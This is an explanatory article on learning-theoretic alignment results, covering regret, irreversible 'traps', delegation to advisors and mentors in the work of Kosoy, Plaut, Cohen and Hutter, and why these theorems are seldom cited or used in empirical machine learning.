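# Why learning-theoretic alignment results rarely reach empirical machine learning practice

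## Regret, traps and advisors

Learning-theoretic alignment is a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical guarantees about agents that learn. In most AI safety work, researchers train a system, test it and change what fails. Learning-theoretic researchers instead define good behaviour precisely, then look for an algorithm that provably meets the definition. Since 2017, Vanessa Kosoy and a few other researchers have proved such results for a hard version of the learning problem, in which some mistakes are permanent and the agent may ask someone better informed for help. The people who build and deploy AI systems seldom cite these theorems and hardly ever use them, and researchers disagree about why.

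### Regret

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what happens and collects numerical rewards. Theorists usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, rewards (usually between 0 and 1) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so its policy must use the history it has seen.

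Regret is the price of that ignorance. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after T steps as

Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where ρ* is the average reward per step of the best policy and the r's are the rewards the learner actually collects, early blunders included. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Theorists call an algorithm with this guarantee "no-regret", although its total regret may keep growing forever. An agent with linear regret goes on losing a fixed share of the available reward however long it runs.

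The simplest case is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers and only one state. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates it with a version in which one lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent that picks levers by coin flip earns on average 1/6 less per pull than one that always pulls the better lever, or about 1,667 less over 10,000 pulls, so its regret grows linearly with the number of pulls.

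Now take an agent that tries each lever k times and then sticks with whichever paid more. The trial period costs k/3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, puts the chance of settling on the wrong lever at no more than e^(−k/18), and that error would cost 1/3 on every remaining pull. With k = 166, the expected regret over 10,000 pulls is below 56. For a million pulls k should rise to 249, and the expected regret is then below 84. A hundred times as many pulls have raised the regret by about half. (If k stayed at 166 for ever, the small chance of a wrong choice would make regret linear again. The trial period has to lengthen with the logarithm of T.)

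### Traps

A bandit agent can still do well after a bad pull because the pull leaves the machine unchanged. In an MDP, an action can also change what is possible afterwards. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent starts in state s₁ and earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to s₂, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

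No algorithm does well in both environments. Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is b. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both. In the first environment, the agent falls into s₂ with probability p and then loses 1 on each of the next T steps, so its expected regret is at least pT. By the same reasoning, its expected regret in the second is at least (1 − p)T. These bounds add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2, and every algorithm has linear regret in at least one environment. More computing power or a cleverer way of exploring does not help, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by taking an action that may trap it.

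*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no information about which is which. An untried action could lead to either outcome, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. The observation predates both papers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a linear-regret example of this kind to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) uses the word "traps" for irreversible actions and proposes a weaker, worst-case standard of success for environments that contain them.

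Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent has reached it. She also defines traps through actions: an action is safe if the best long-run value attainable after it equals the best attainable from the current state, and any other action enters a trap. Long-run value here means value in the limit where the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present. On this definition, a terrible state that every policy eventually reaches is not a trap, because reaching it doesn't make the agent do worse than the best policy.

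The impossibility arises because the agent must do well in whichever of several environments turns out to be real. An agent that always plays a has zero regret in the first of Kosoy's two environments, and if its designer knew that environment was the real one, there would be nothing to learn. The problem arises even though the agent has only two environments to consider, the fewest that leave any uncertainty, and one of them is real.

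### What the usual assumptions give up

Since nothing can be proved about learning in arbitrary environments, theorists add assumptions. A common one is that training consists of episodes, and the environment returns to its starting state after each. Some versions drop the physical reset, take whatever happened in earlier episodes as given, and count only the agent's regret in the current one. Either way, a fatal error adds regret in at most one episode. This assumption suits video games and simulators, but Kosoy objects that it permits many fatal mistakes during training. Algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in this sense for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. They are therefore unsuitable for learning to perform surgery or fly an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulator captures everything that matters.

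Other theorists assume that the agent can always get back. Auer and colleagues measure how hard this is with the diameter D of an MDP: the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, using the best route. For an MDP with S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret is at most of order D·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(D·S·A·T). The diameter belongs in such a bound because exploring may drop the agent in a bad region from which it needs about D steps to return. If there is no return, D is infinite and the upper bound is empty. An MDP with finite diameter is "communicating". (Many authors say "ergodic" for the same thing, though Auer and colleagues reserve that word for the stronger condition that every policy eventually visits every state.)

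Reinforcement learning researchers outside the alignment field have known for years how unrealistic this assumption is. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) complained that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own. Their remedy was to permit only exploration from which the agent could return home with a probability the user chooses. They proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently), so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check, and ran the method on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells. The method relies on beliefs about places the agent has not yet visited, so the agent still needs some prior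 knowledge. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still makes the older assumption, as its title indicates, while *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) treats "fatal states" as one of several ways ergodicity can fail.

A milder condition is recoverability. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. They proved sublinear regret for a very broad class of environments, provided the environment is recoverable. This means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to some time can still switch to the best policy and regain most of the value, with the loss from switching shrinking over time. They describe the condition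 as unavoidable for a regret bound. It covers far more than MDPs but, like a finite diameter, excludes traps.

Another option is to judge the agent only from its current position. "Asymptotic optimality" requires the agent's prospects to approach the best prospects available given everything that has already happened. The weakness is that an agent in a trap meets this standard whatever it does, because all its actions are equally useless. Cohen and colleagues considered agents that meet a strong version of the standard in every computable environment, and assumed that the environment does not offer near-maximal reward for ever. They showed that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". The guarantee requires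 too much exploration for the agent to be safe.

### Advisors

Unless we assume a more forgiving environment or relax the definition of success, the agent needs outside information. Some researchers assume that a designer can specify in advance which actions are safe. Kosoy instead uses a human advisor, because much of what people know about danger is hard to write down. In her setting, the agent can delegate at any step. The advisor then chooses the action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the choice and the result. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the agent can ask a "mentor" to show what they would do in the current state. Delegations and requests to a mentor are also called queries.

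The proof with the two environments required the agent to take its first action without knowing which environment it was in. If the agent instead delegates that action to an advisor who knows the environment, the advisor plays *a* in the first and *b* in the second, and the agent learns which environment it is in from a single query. This depends entirely on the advisor's knowledge. In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy concedes that the assumption cannot be dropped, because when an action is a trap in some worlds and necessary in others, and nothing observable distinguishes them beforehand, no agent can guarantee a good result.

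The advisor need not be perfect. Kosoy (2019) requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who has at least some small probability of choosing an optimal action in every state. Plaut and colleagues allow a suboptimal mentor but redefine regret as the difference between what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state and what the agent earns. An agent that always asks has no regret under this definition, so they also require the total number of queries to grow sublinearly, meaning that the agent asks less and less often. Both papers prove that agents can satisfy requirements of this kind, under further assumptions.

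One of those assumptions is realizability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible advisor policy, and the real pair must be on the list. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class, which implies nothing about how good the mentor is. Realizability is convenient in a proof, but it is hard to believe that it holds in the real world. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a sympathetic outsider's explanation of her work, points out that a true model of the universe would have to include the atoms of the computer running the agent.

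### The agenda, current practice and uptake

Delegation is one strand of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least to conjecture it on strong grounds. The model for such a proof is a regret bound. If the reward represents what people want, the bound limits how far the agent falls short of it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's restatement of the programme, starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, and lists problems with using it as a model of real agents. These include traps, limited computation, the failure of realizability, and goals that concern things the agent never directly observes. The theorems about advisors bear on a practical problem more directly than most of the rest of the agenda.

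"Practice" in 2026 mostly means language-model agents. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, then trains it on examples of good responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and a person, a program or another model scores the attempts. This stage resembles the episodic setting, because a coding task typically begins from a fresh copy of the same files and a wrecked copy is easy to replace. In deployment, the developer or a customer connects the model to tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, and the model works through long tasks, usually without further changes to the network. Damage at this stage, such as a deleted database, may be permanent. The usual precautions are tests before release, limits on what the tools can do, requests for human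 approval and software that monitors the agent's actions. Some of these resemble delegation, but developers do not normally derive them from a regret bound or write down the set of environments over which such a bound would hold.

A theorem can reach empirical machine learning practice in three ways. The weakest is citation by someone outside the group that proved it. In a stronger form, an experimenter uses the theorem's problem statement, for example by building a test in which some errors are permanent and requests for help are scarce, and then tries whatever method seems promising. In the strongest form, a system decides when to ask for help, or which actions to rule out, using a procedure taken from the theorem or its proof.

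Plaut and colleagues cite Kosoy (2019) prominently but use a different algorithm. They name it as one of only two earlier works they know of that use outside help to bound regret on reward in MDPs where some states may be unreachable from others. Kosoy's agent updates probabilities over a list of hypotheses, while theirs asks for help when the current state is too far from the relevant states it has already asked about. Credit for the problem statement is harder to assign, because Kosoy traces the "ask for help" setting to work by Clouse in 1997. The paper by Plaut and colleagues is also theoretical, so even a large debt to Kosoy would not bring her result into a trained system. Engineering teams can also adopt a method without citing its source, so citation counts alone cannot settle how far these theorems have spread.

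## What the theorems on traps and advisors prove

### Kosoy's forum posts of 2017

Kosoy published her first theorems about advisors in 2017, as posts on an online forum for alignment researchers. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent knows neither its environment nor the reward function, and it never observes its rewards. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function, so the agent has to learn from the advisor's choices which actions are safe and which are worth taking.

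In the comments, Kosoy illustrates the theorem with three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap with reward 0 forever, action 1 earns 0 for one step, and action 2 earns 1. The advisor chooses at random, almost never picks action 0, and picks action 2 slightly more often than action 1, so an agent that always delegated would earn only about 1/2 per step. The agent does not know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses, one for each way of relabelling the actions. It delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor picks most often, and takes that action from then on. With a planning horizon of t steps, it delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, and its average reward approaches 1 as t grows.

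Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who is more careful the longer the horizon, so that the probability of ever falling into the trap goes to zero. She used this requirement to answer a reader's objection that an advisor who chooses at random has some chance of entering the trap, and that any such chance makes regret linear. The theorem's conditions would be hard for a human advisor to meet, because they would have to match their caution to how far ahead the agent plans and also favour the optimal action over every other.

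Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxed these demands by letting the agent see its rewards. The advisor only has to be "ε-sane", which means that it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than ε. It may otherwise make harmless mistakes. The new theorem covers only finite MDPs, whereas the earlier one covers general environments. The new guarantee is also a little weaker, with regret of order n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3) over a horizon of n steps.

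A step in the proof assumes that every state can be reached from the starting state. This discards only states the agent could never reach, so any trap the agent can reach remains, although one commenter suspected that the step limited even this result to environments without traps.

Kosoy also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are no longer reliable, for instance because someone has tampered with the channel that carries them. The advisor then has to be sane only in uncorrupted states, and must never move from one of them into a corrupt state. The same regret bound holds. Kosoy conceded that the assumption was still unrealistic for humans, because it requires an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. She ultimately wanted to model AI systems that mitigate catastrophes. A follow-up post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), divides the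 uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending. In dangerous states the advisor may lose some long-term value, and the regret bound depends partly on how long mitigation is expected to take. Kosoy left both extensions out of her 2019 paper. *New paper* (2019) summarises them in an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she was a research associate, and adds that protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

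### The 2019 theorem

The October 2017 bound shows only how regret depends on the horizon. A February 2018 post, *More precise regret bound for DRL*, makes the other factors explicit, and the theorem in the 2019 paper was developed from that post.

The agent starts with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, which it considers equally likely. The advisor is ε-sane under each hypothesis. The agent knows the reward in each state. A reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With α = 1 − γ, the agent effectively plans about 1/α steps ahead, and this horizon has the same role as T in the definition of regret.

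Kosoy's algorithm is posterior sampling with a safety check. The agent draws a new hypothesis at the start of each fixed-length interval, and at each step it considers the action that would be optimal under that hypothesis. Before acting, it checks the action against every hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it, since a sane advisor never enters a trap and the action is therefore safe. If the advisor would never take the action under even one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor. It then updates its beliefs on the new state and on whatever the advisor did.

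After each update, the agent discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. Without this rule, one far-fetched hypothesis could make the agent delegate indefinitely. But the agent takes a calculated risk each time it discards a hypothesis, since that hypothesis may be true.

Let τ be the length of an interval, A the number of actions, and B a measure of how costly a non-fatal error can be. Averaged over the N hypotheses, the agent's regret per step is at most a constant times

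ηN + B/τ + √(ατ·ln N/η) + (ατ·ln N/η²)·(1/ε + A).

The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second term, B/τ, is the loss from ending intervals in worse states than the best policy would have reached. The third, the square root, is the reward lost within intervals by following a false hypothesis before the evidence counts against it. The fourth is the cost of delegating to an imperfect advisor. Raising the threshold η increases the first term and reduces the last two. Lengthening the intervals reduces the second term and increases the last two. Kosoy lets η shrink like α^(1/4) and τ grow like α^(−1/4), which makes all four terms of order α^(1/4). Over a horizon of 1/α steps, total regret is then of order α^(−3/4), the same rate as in 2017. The agent must know α in advance, because η and τ depend on it.

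The number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4), and the reason is that the agent has only so much to learn. Its initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. In the typical case, the agent delegates because the advisor would take the candidate action with probability above ε under one surviving hypothesis and never under another. Each surviving hypothesis has probability at least η, so watching the advisor reduces the uncertainty by at least the order of ηε on average. About ln N/(ηε) delegations use it up. (With a horizon of 10,000 steps, α^(−3/4) is 1,000 and α^(−1/4) is 10, before constants that grow with N.)

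An agent that always delegated to the advisor would not meet the regret bound. A bandit has no traps, so even an advisor who pulls levers at random counts as sane, and copying that advisor forever gives linear regret. The agent relies on the advisor for safety and for occasional evidence of what is optimal, but it must choose better actions than the advisor does.

### The algorithm worked by hand

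In both environments from the impossibility proof, the agent starts in s₁. In the first, *b* leads to the trap, so a sane advisor in s₁ always plays *a*. In the second, *a* leads to the trap, so a sane advisor there always plays *b*. In this example, the agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, the threshold η is 0.1, and the first environment is the real one.

Suppose the agent draws the second hypothesis, which is false. Its candidate action is *b*. Under the first hypothesis the advisor never plays *b* in s₁, so *b* fails the safety check and the agent delegates. The advisor plays *a*, and the agent stays in s₁. This outcome has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, where the advisor never plays *a*, so by Bayes' rule the agent updates the probabilities of the two hypotheses to 1 and 0. From the next step on, *a* passes the check and *b* fails, so the agent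 always plays *a*, never delegates again, and has zero regret. If the agent had drawn the first hypothesis instead, its candidate would have been *a*, which fails the check against the second hypothesis, so it would also have delegated.

The agent takes longer to learn which environment it is in if the advisor rarely takes the correct action. Suppose there is a third action *c* that is harmless in both environments but forfeits one step's reward, and that in either environment the advisor plays *c* with probability 9/10 and otherwise makes the correct choice of *a* or *b*. The agent can't distinguish the environments by seeing *c*, so it delegates ten times on average before it learns which one it is in. This is why 1/ε appears in the bounds.

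The threshold matters when the evidence is only statistical. Suppose instead that the advisor plays *c* with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. Each *c* then multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 5/9. After four in a row its probability is about 0.087, so the agent discards it and soon starts playing *a*, although it has never seen the advisor do so. If the second hypothesis were true, playing *a* would end the agent's rewards. An advisor in the second environment would play *c* four times in a row with probability 1/16, and the term ηN has to allow for the resulting mistakes.

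### Rollouts and pessimism

A helper can also tell the agent what would happen rather than what to do. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent specify a policy and request a rollout, a sample of what would follow if it used that policy. For a large class of MDPs with irreversible actions, they prove that what they call active regret is of order √T after T steps, and that the agent needs only about log T steps of rollout. Their algorithm also did better than two standard methods, R-Max and UCRL, in some illustrative grid worlds. These rates look much better than Kosoy's. But in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that the rates depend on a parameter that roughly reflects how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both the regret and the number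 of rollouts grow linearly with T.

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) relies more on caution than on the advisor's judgement. It has a countable, possibly infinite, list of world-models in which the next observation may depend on the entire past. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Suppose β is 0.95 and three models have probabilities 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The agent considers only the first two. A policy worth 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second then loses to one worth 0.5 in both, even though the first policy is better on average. This agent hardly explores, so it can also defer to a mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, calculates what that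 mentor would achieve in that world, and defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's prospects are at least as good as the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. These results give no rate, and they compare agent and mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached, so they do not by themselves rule out an earlier disaster. Another theorem addresses this risk. For any event in a chosen complexity class, designers can set β so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never makes the event happen unless the mentor has done so first. The designers do not have to be able to describe the event, so the guarantee can cover failures nobody has thought of in advance. However, computing the agent's beliefs is intractable in general.

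### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent relies on similarity between situations, so it doesn't have to keep a probability for every possible world. In each of T rounds, it receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's, and it must go to zero as T grows. The usual requirement, that average regret go to zero, would be too weak, because an agent could meet it and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe at some point.

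The key assumption is local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x and μ is the payoff, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant. An action that the mentor recommends for one input is therefore nearly as safe for a similar one. The agent does not need to know L, but it has to be able to measure the distance from a new input to earlier ones.

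Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Their proof cuts this interval into sections and makes one of two actions correct in each, independently of the others. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent has to guess most of the time. Local generalization keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but if there are also far fewer sections than rounds, these risks accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, while a mentor who knows the correct actions faces no risk.

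The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. A finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that the probability of any region of inputs never exceeds a fixed multiple, 1/σ, of its probability under a baseline distribution. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition.

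Under either condition, a fairly simple algorithm works. Hedge, a standard method, gives each policy a weight and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting, the agent also compares the input with stored inputs for which the mentor recommended the same action, and asks for help if none is close enough. This limits how bad any one mistake can be. If n numbers describe an input, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The paper left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets.

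### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues, a group that includes the same three researchers, answered the question with three reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

The proof begins with a learner that predicts the mentor's action in each round and is always told the right answer afterwards. To save queries, a new learner asks the mentor with probability k/T in each round and runs the old algorithm only on the rounds in which it asked. If the old algorithm has regret R(k) after k rounds, the new one has regret at most (T/k)·R(k) after T rounds, because the sampled rounds are representative of the rest. Under realizability, the mentor's policy is in the class, so one of the candidate policies makes no mistakes and R(k) grows only with the logarithm of k. Without realizability, the typical bound is about √k,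 which is too weak for the last reduction to give sublinear regret.

The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states. In the paper's example of similar states, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry much the same risk of cancer. Suppose the learner proposes to send home a patient with a 3.1 mm spot. The agent looks up the most similar earlier case in which the mentor sent the patient home. If that spot measured 3 mm, the agent follows the proposal. If it measured 1 mm, the agent asks the mentor, even if it has seen many 3 mm spots for which the mentor ordered a biopsy. If the agent accepts distances up to δ without asking, the loss from a mistake is at most Lδ.

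The third reduction shows that the unchanged algorithm also earns high reward in MDPs. The agent and mentor start from the same state but may reach different ones, so the agent can lose reward both by being in worse states and by acting worse in them. Plaut and colleagues separate these two losses by considering what the mentor would earn in the states the agent visits. The loss from worse actions is easier to bound. To bound the loss from worse states, they use the fact that the agent never sees payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the bound on catastrophe holds simultaneously for all payoff functions with local generalization. They can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving into particular sets of states, and they conclude that the agent is never much more likely than the mentor to be in a bad set of states. Since the reward per step is at most 1,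 regret in the MDP is at most T + 1 times regret in the catastrophe problem. Regret in the catastrophe problem goes to zero, so regret in the MDP is sublinear in T.

Regret and the number of queries are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to logarithms and constants. The exponent depends on the dimension n of the state space because the agent may need on the order of (1/δ)ⁿ queries to have a stored case within distance δ of every point. That number must grow more slowly than T, which limits how fast δ can shrink. The proof uses δ = T^(−1/(n+1)). With k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random queries, the first reduction leaves about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Each mistake causes a loss of up to Lδ, and the third reduction multiplies the total by T. The product T·δ·T^(1/(2n+2)) is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 and 21/22 for n = 10.

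When a mentor is available, traps do not make this rate any slower. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for infinite MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent under a similar smoothness assumption.

The drawback of this generality is that the agent ignores rewards. The theorem holds for any reward function, but it guarantees only that the agent does about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, observes rewards and approaches the optimum even with an advisor who seldom acts optimally.

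### Sets of probability distributions

All these guarantees need some form of realizability, which Appel and Kosoy have worked on weakening. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions (a set that contains every mixture of its members) instead of a single distribution. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies within the set. The actual distribution may be different each time, and may even be the worst member of the set for the agent, selected in response to what the agent has done. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot could have fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for how people behave.

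The reference policy changes too. Suppose a hypothesis puts the probability that a coin lands heads anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.3 or bet on heads for a reward of 1. Under this hypothesis, betting earns at least 0.4 on average, so regret measures how far the agent falls short of 0.4 per toss, even if the coin actually lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it means measuring the agent against a lower reward.

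For learning in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Traps are a separate problem. The bound for episodes assumes that the agent starts afresh each episode, and its setting has no advisor. Weakening the realizability assumption would not help in the example with *a* and *b* either, because the true environment is already on the agent's list.

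### The results compared

None of these theorems has every desirable property. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor at a known rate, but only in finite environments. Cohen and Hutter's agent can do so in far more general environments, but their theorem gives no rate. Plaut and colleagues prove a rate for infinitely many states, but don't guarantee that the agent improves on its mentor.

| Result | Help assumed | State space | Reference policy | Computability |
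|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | Advisor never enters a trap and acts optimally with probability above ε | Finite | Optimal policy | Explicit algorithm for a finite list of hypotheses |
| Maillard and colleagues | Rollouts of any policy the agent specifies | Finite | Their own measure, "active regret" | Ran on small grid worlds |
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor whose policy is on a countable list | Unrestricted; the whole history may matter | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Intractable in general |
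| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Mentor from a known, learnable class, with local generalization | Infinite, n dimensions | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Explicit algorithm; slow for large policy classes |
| Plaut and colleagues | The same | Infinite, n dimensions | Mentor, from the same starting state | Explicit algorithm; expensive, and needs exact distances between states |
| Appel and Kosoy | None | Finite in the episodic case | Best worst-case policy | Not efficient |

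## How often the work is cited, and where it is published

Kosoy's October 2017 post on merely sane advisors has a score of 1 on the Alignment Forum, where a score is the sum of readers' weighted votes. Its only two comments are by Michael Cohen, who later proved theorems about mentors himself. The February 2020 post in which Cohen and Hutter announced their result on pessimistic agents has a score of 28 on the same forum. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in interest, because the forum opened only in 2018, after Kosoy's post appeared, and many of its first readers would have had no chance to vote there. Still, neither score suggests a large audience.

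### Venues

In 2019 MIRI announced that Kosoy would present her paper at SafeML, a workshop at ICLR. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the three leading machine learning conferences. Workshops are side meetings with lighter review, and their papers do not normally appear in the conference proceedings. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists Kosoy's paper as a preprint. Anyone citing her theorems on corrupted states and catastrophe mitigation still has to cite a forum post.

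Later papers on advisors, and Appel and Kosoy's work on sets of distributions, appeared in more prominent venues. The table is current as of December 2026.

| Paper | First public version | Venue | On the main programme of ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2019) | Forum post in 2017, paper in 2019 | SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019 | No |
| Maillard and colleagues | 2019 | HAL, a French open archive, which records no journal or conference | No |
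| Cohen and Hutter | Forum post in February 2020 | Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) 2020 | No |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | February 2024 | ICML 2025 | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues | February 2025 | Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026 | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | 2025 | COLT 2025 | No |

Four of the six have passed full peer review at respected venues, but three of those came out in 2025 or 2026. The other appeared at COLT, a conference devoted to theory, as did one of the three. Only Plaut, Zhu and Russell have presented an advisor theorem in the main programme of a conference that many experimental researchers follow, and they did so less than two years ago. A research group that read the proceedings in the summer of 2025 and started an experiment might not have published the results yet.

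In the proceedings, Cohen and Hutter's COLT paper is 30 pages long and Appel and Kosoy's is 83. Kosoy has told readers, though, that the first 13 pages of the longer paper explain all the results and the rest is proofs.

Cohen is the clearest example of a researcher in this area who publishes through ordinary academic channels. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists work by him at COLT, NeurIPS, two general AI conferences and in the Journal of Machine Learning Research between 2020 and 2025. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. His branch of the work still rarely reaches empirical practice, which suggests that obscurity is not the whole problem.

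### The papers that cite Kosoy

There are no confirmed citation totals for any of the six papers, so the evidence has to come from individual works that cite them. At least two papers from outside Kosoy's group cite her 2019 result.

The earlier paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* by Cohen and colleagues, cites Kosoy's paper as related work. Her paper is reference 33, between two on safe exploration and several on agents that learn from human teachers. The theorem about over-exploring agents does not use her bound.

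Plaut and colleagues give her paper more weight, treating it as a direct predecessor of theirs, although they use a different algorithm. They work on the same problem as well as citing her, which is a closer connection than most citations involve. Neither case involves an experiment or a deployed system.

The two citing groups are also closely connected. Russell co-wrote both of Plaut's papers on asking for help and, according to ML Anthology, a 2025 paper with Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Bengio. The comments on Kosoy's forum post show that Cohen had read it too. The researchers known to have cited Kosoy's paper were therefore already working on irreversible mistakes and knew one another's work. There is no sign in this small sample that anyone from another part of machine learning came across the theorem and found a use for it.

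### The same problem from mainstream authors

Comparing Kosoy's paper with *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, also from 2019, is one way to judge whether her affiliation or vocabulary held it back. Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, Timothy Mann, Ronald Ortner and Shie Mannor, all established in reinforcement learning, wrote *Active Roll-outs*. Ortner helped prove the regret bound based on the diameter of an MDP, a standard reference in the field.

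Like Kosoy, Maillard and colleagues start from the fact that sublinear regret is impossible in environments with traps, and let the learner ask for outside help. Kosoy was apparently unaware of their work, since she wrote that, to the best of her knowledge, no previous author had proved a regret bound for an agent that avoids traps through prior knowledge or human intervention.

Maillard and colleagues had several advantages with a mainstream audience. They used the field's usual terms and reported experiments, though only on small grid worlds. Rollouts are also easier to supply in software than a human who never enters a trap.

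Their paper does not seem to have had much more influence than Kosoy's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell discuss its limits. An experimental paper on training agents to judge from the order of events whether an action can be undone mentions the rollout method in one clause, in a list of four ways to avoid irreversible behaviour. This citation comes from outside the safety field, and no such citation of Kosoy's paper is known. But the experimenters estimated reversibility from the agent's own experience instead of using the rollout algorithm.

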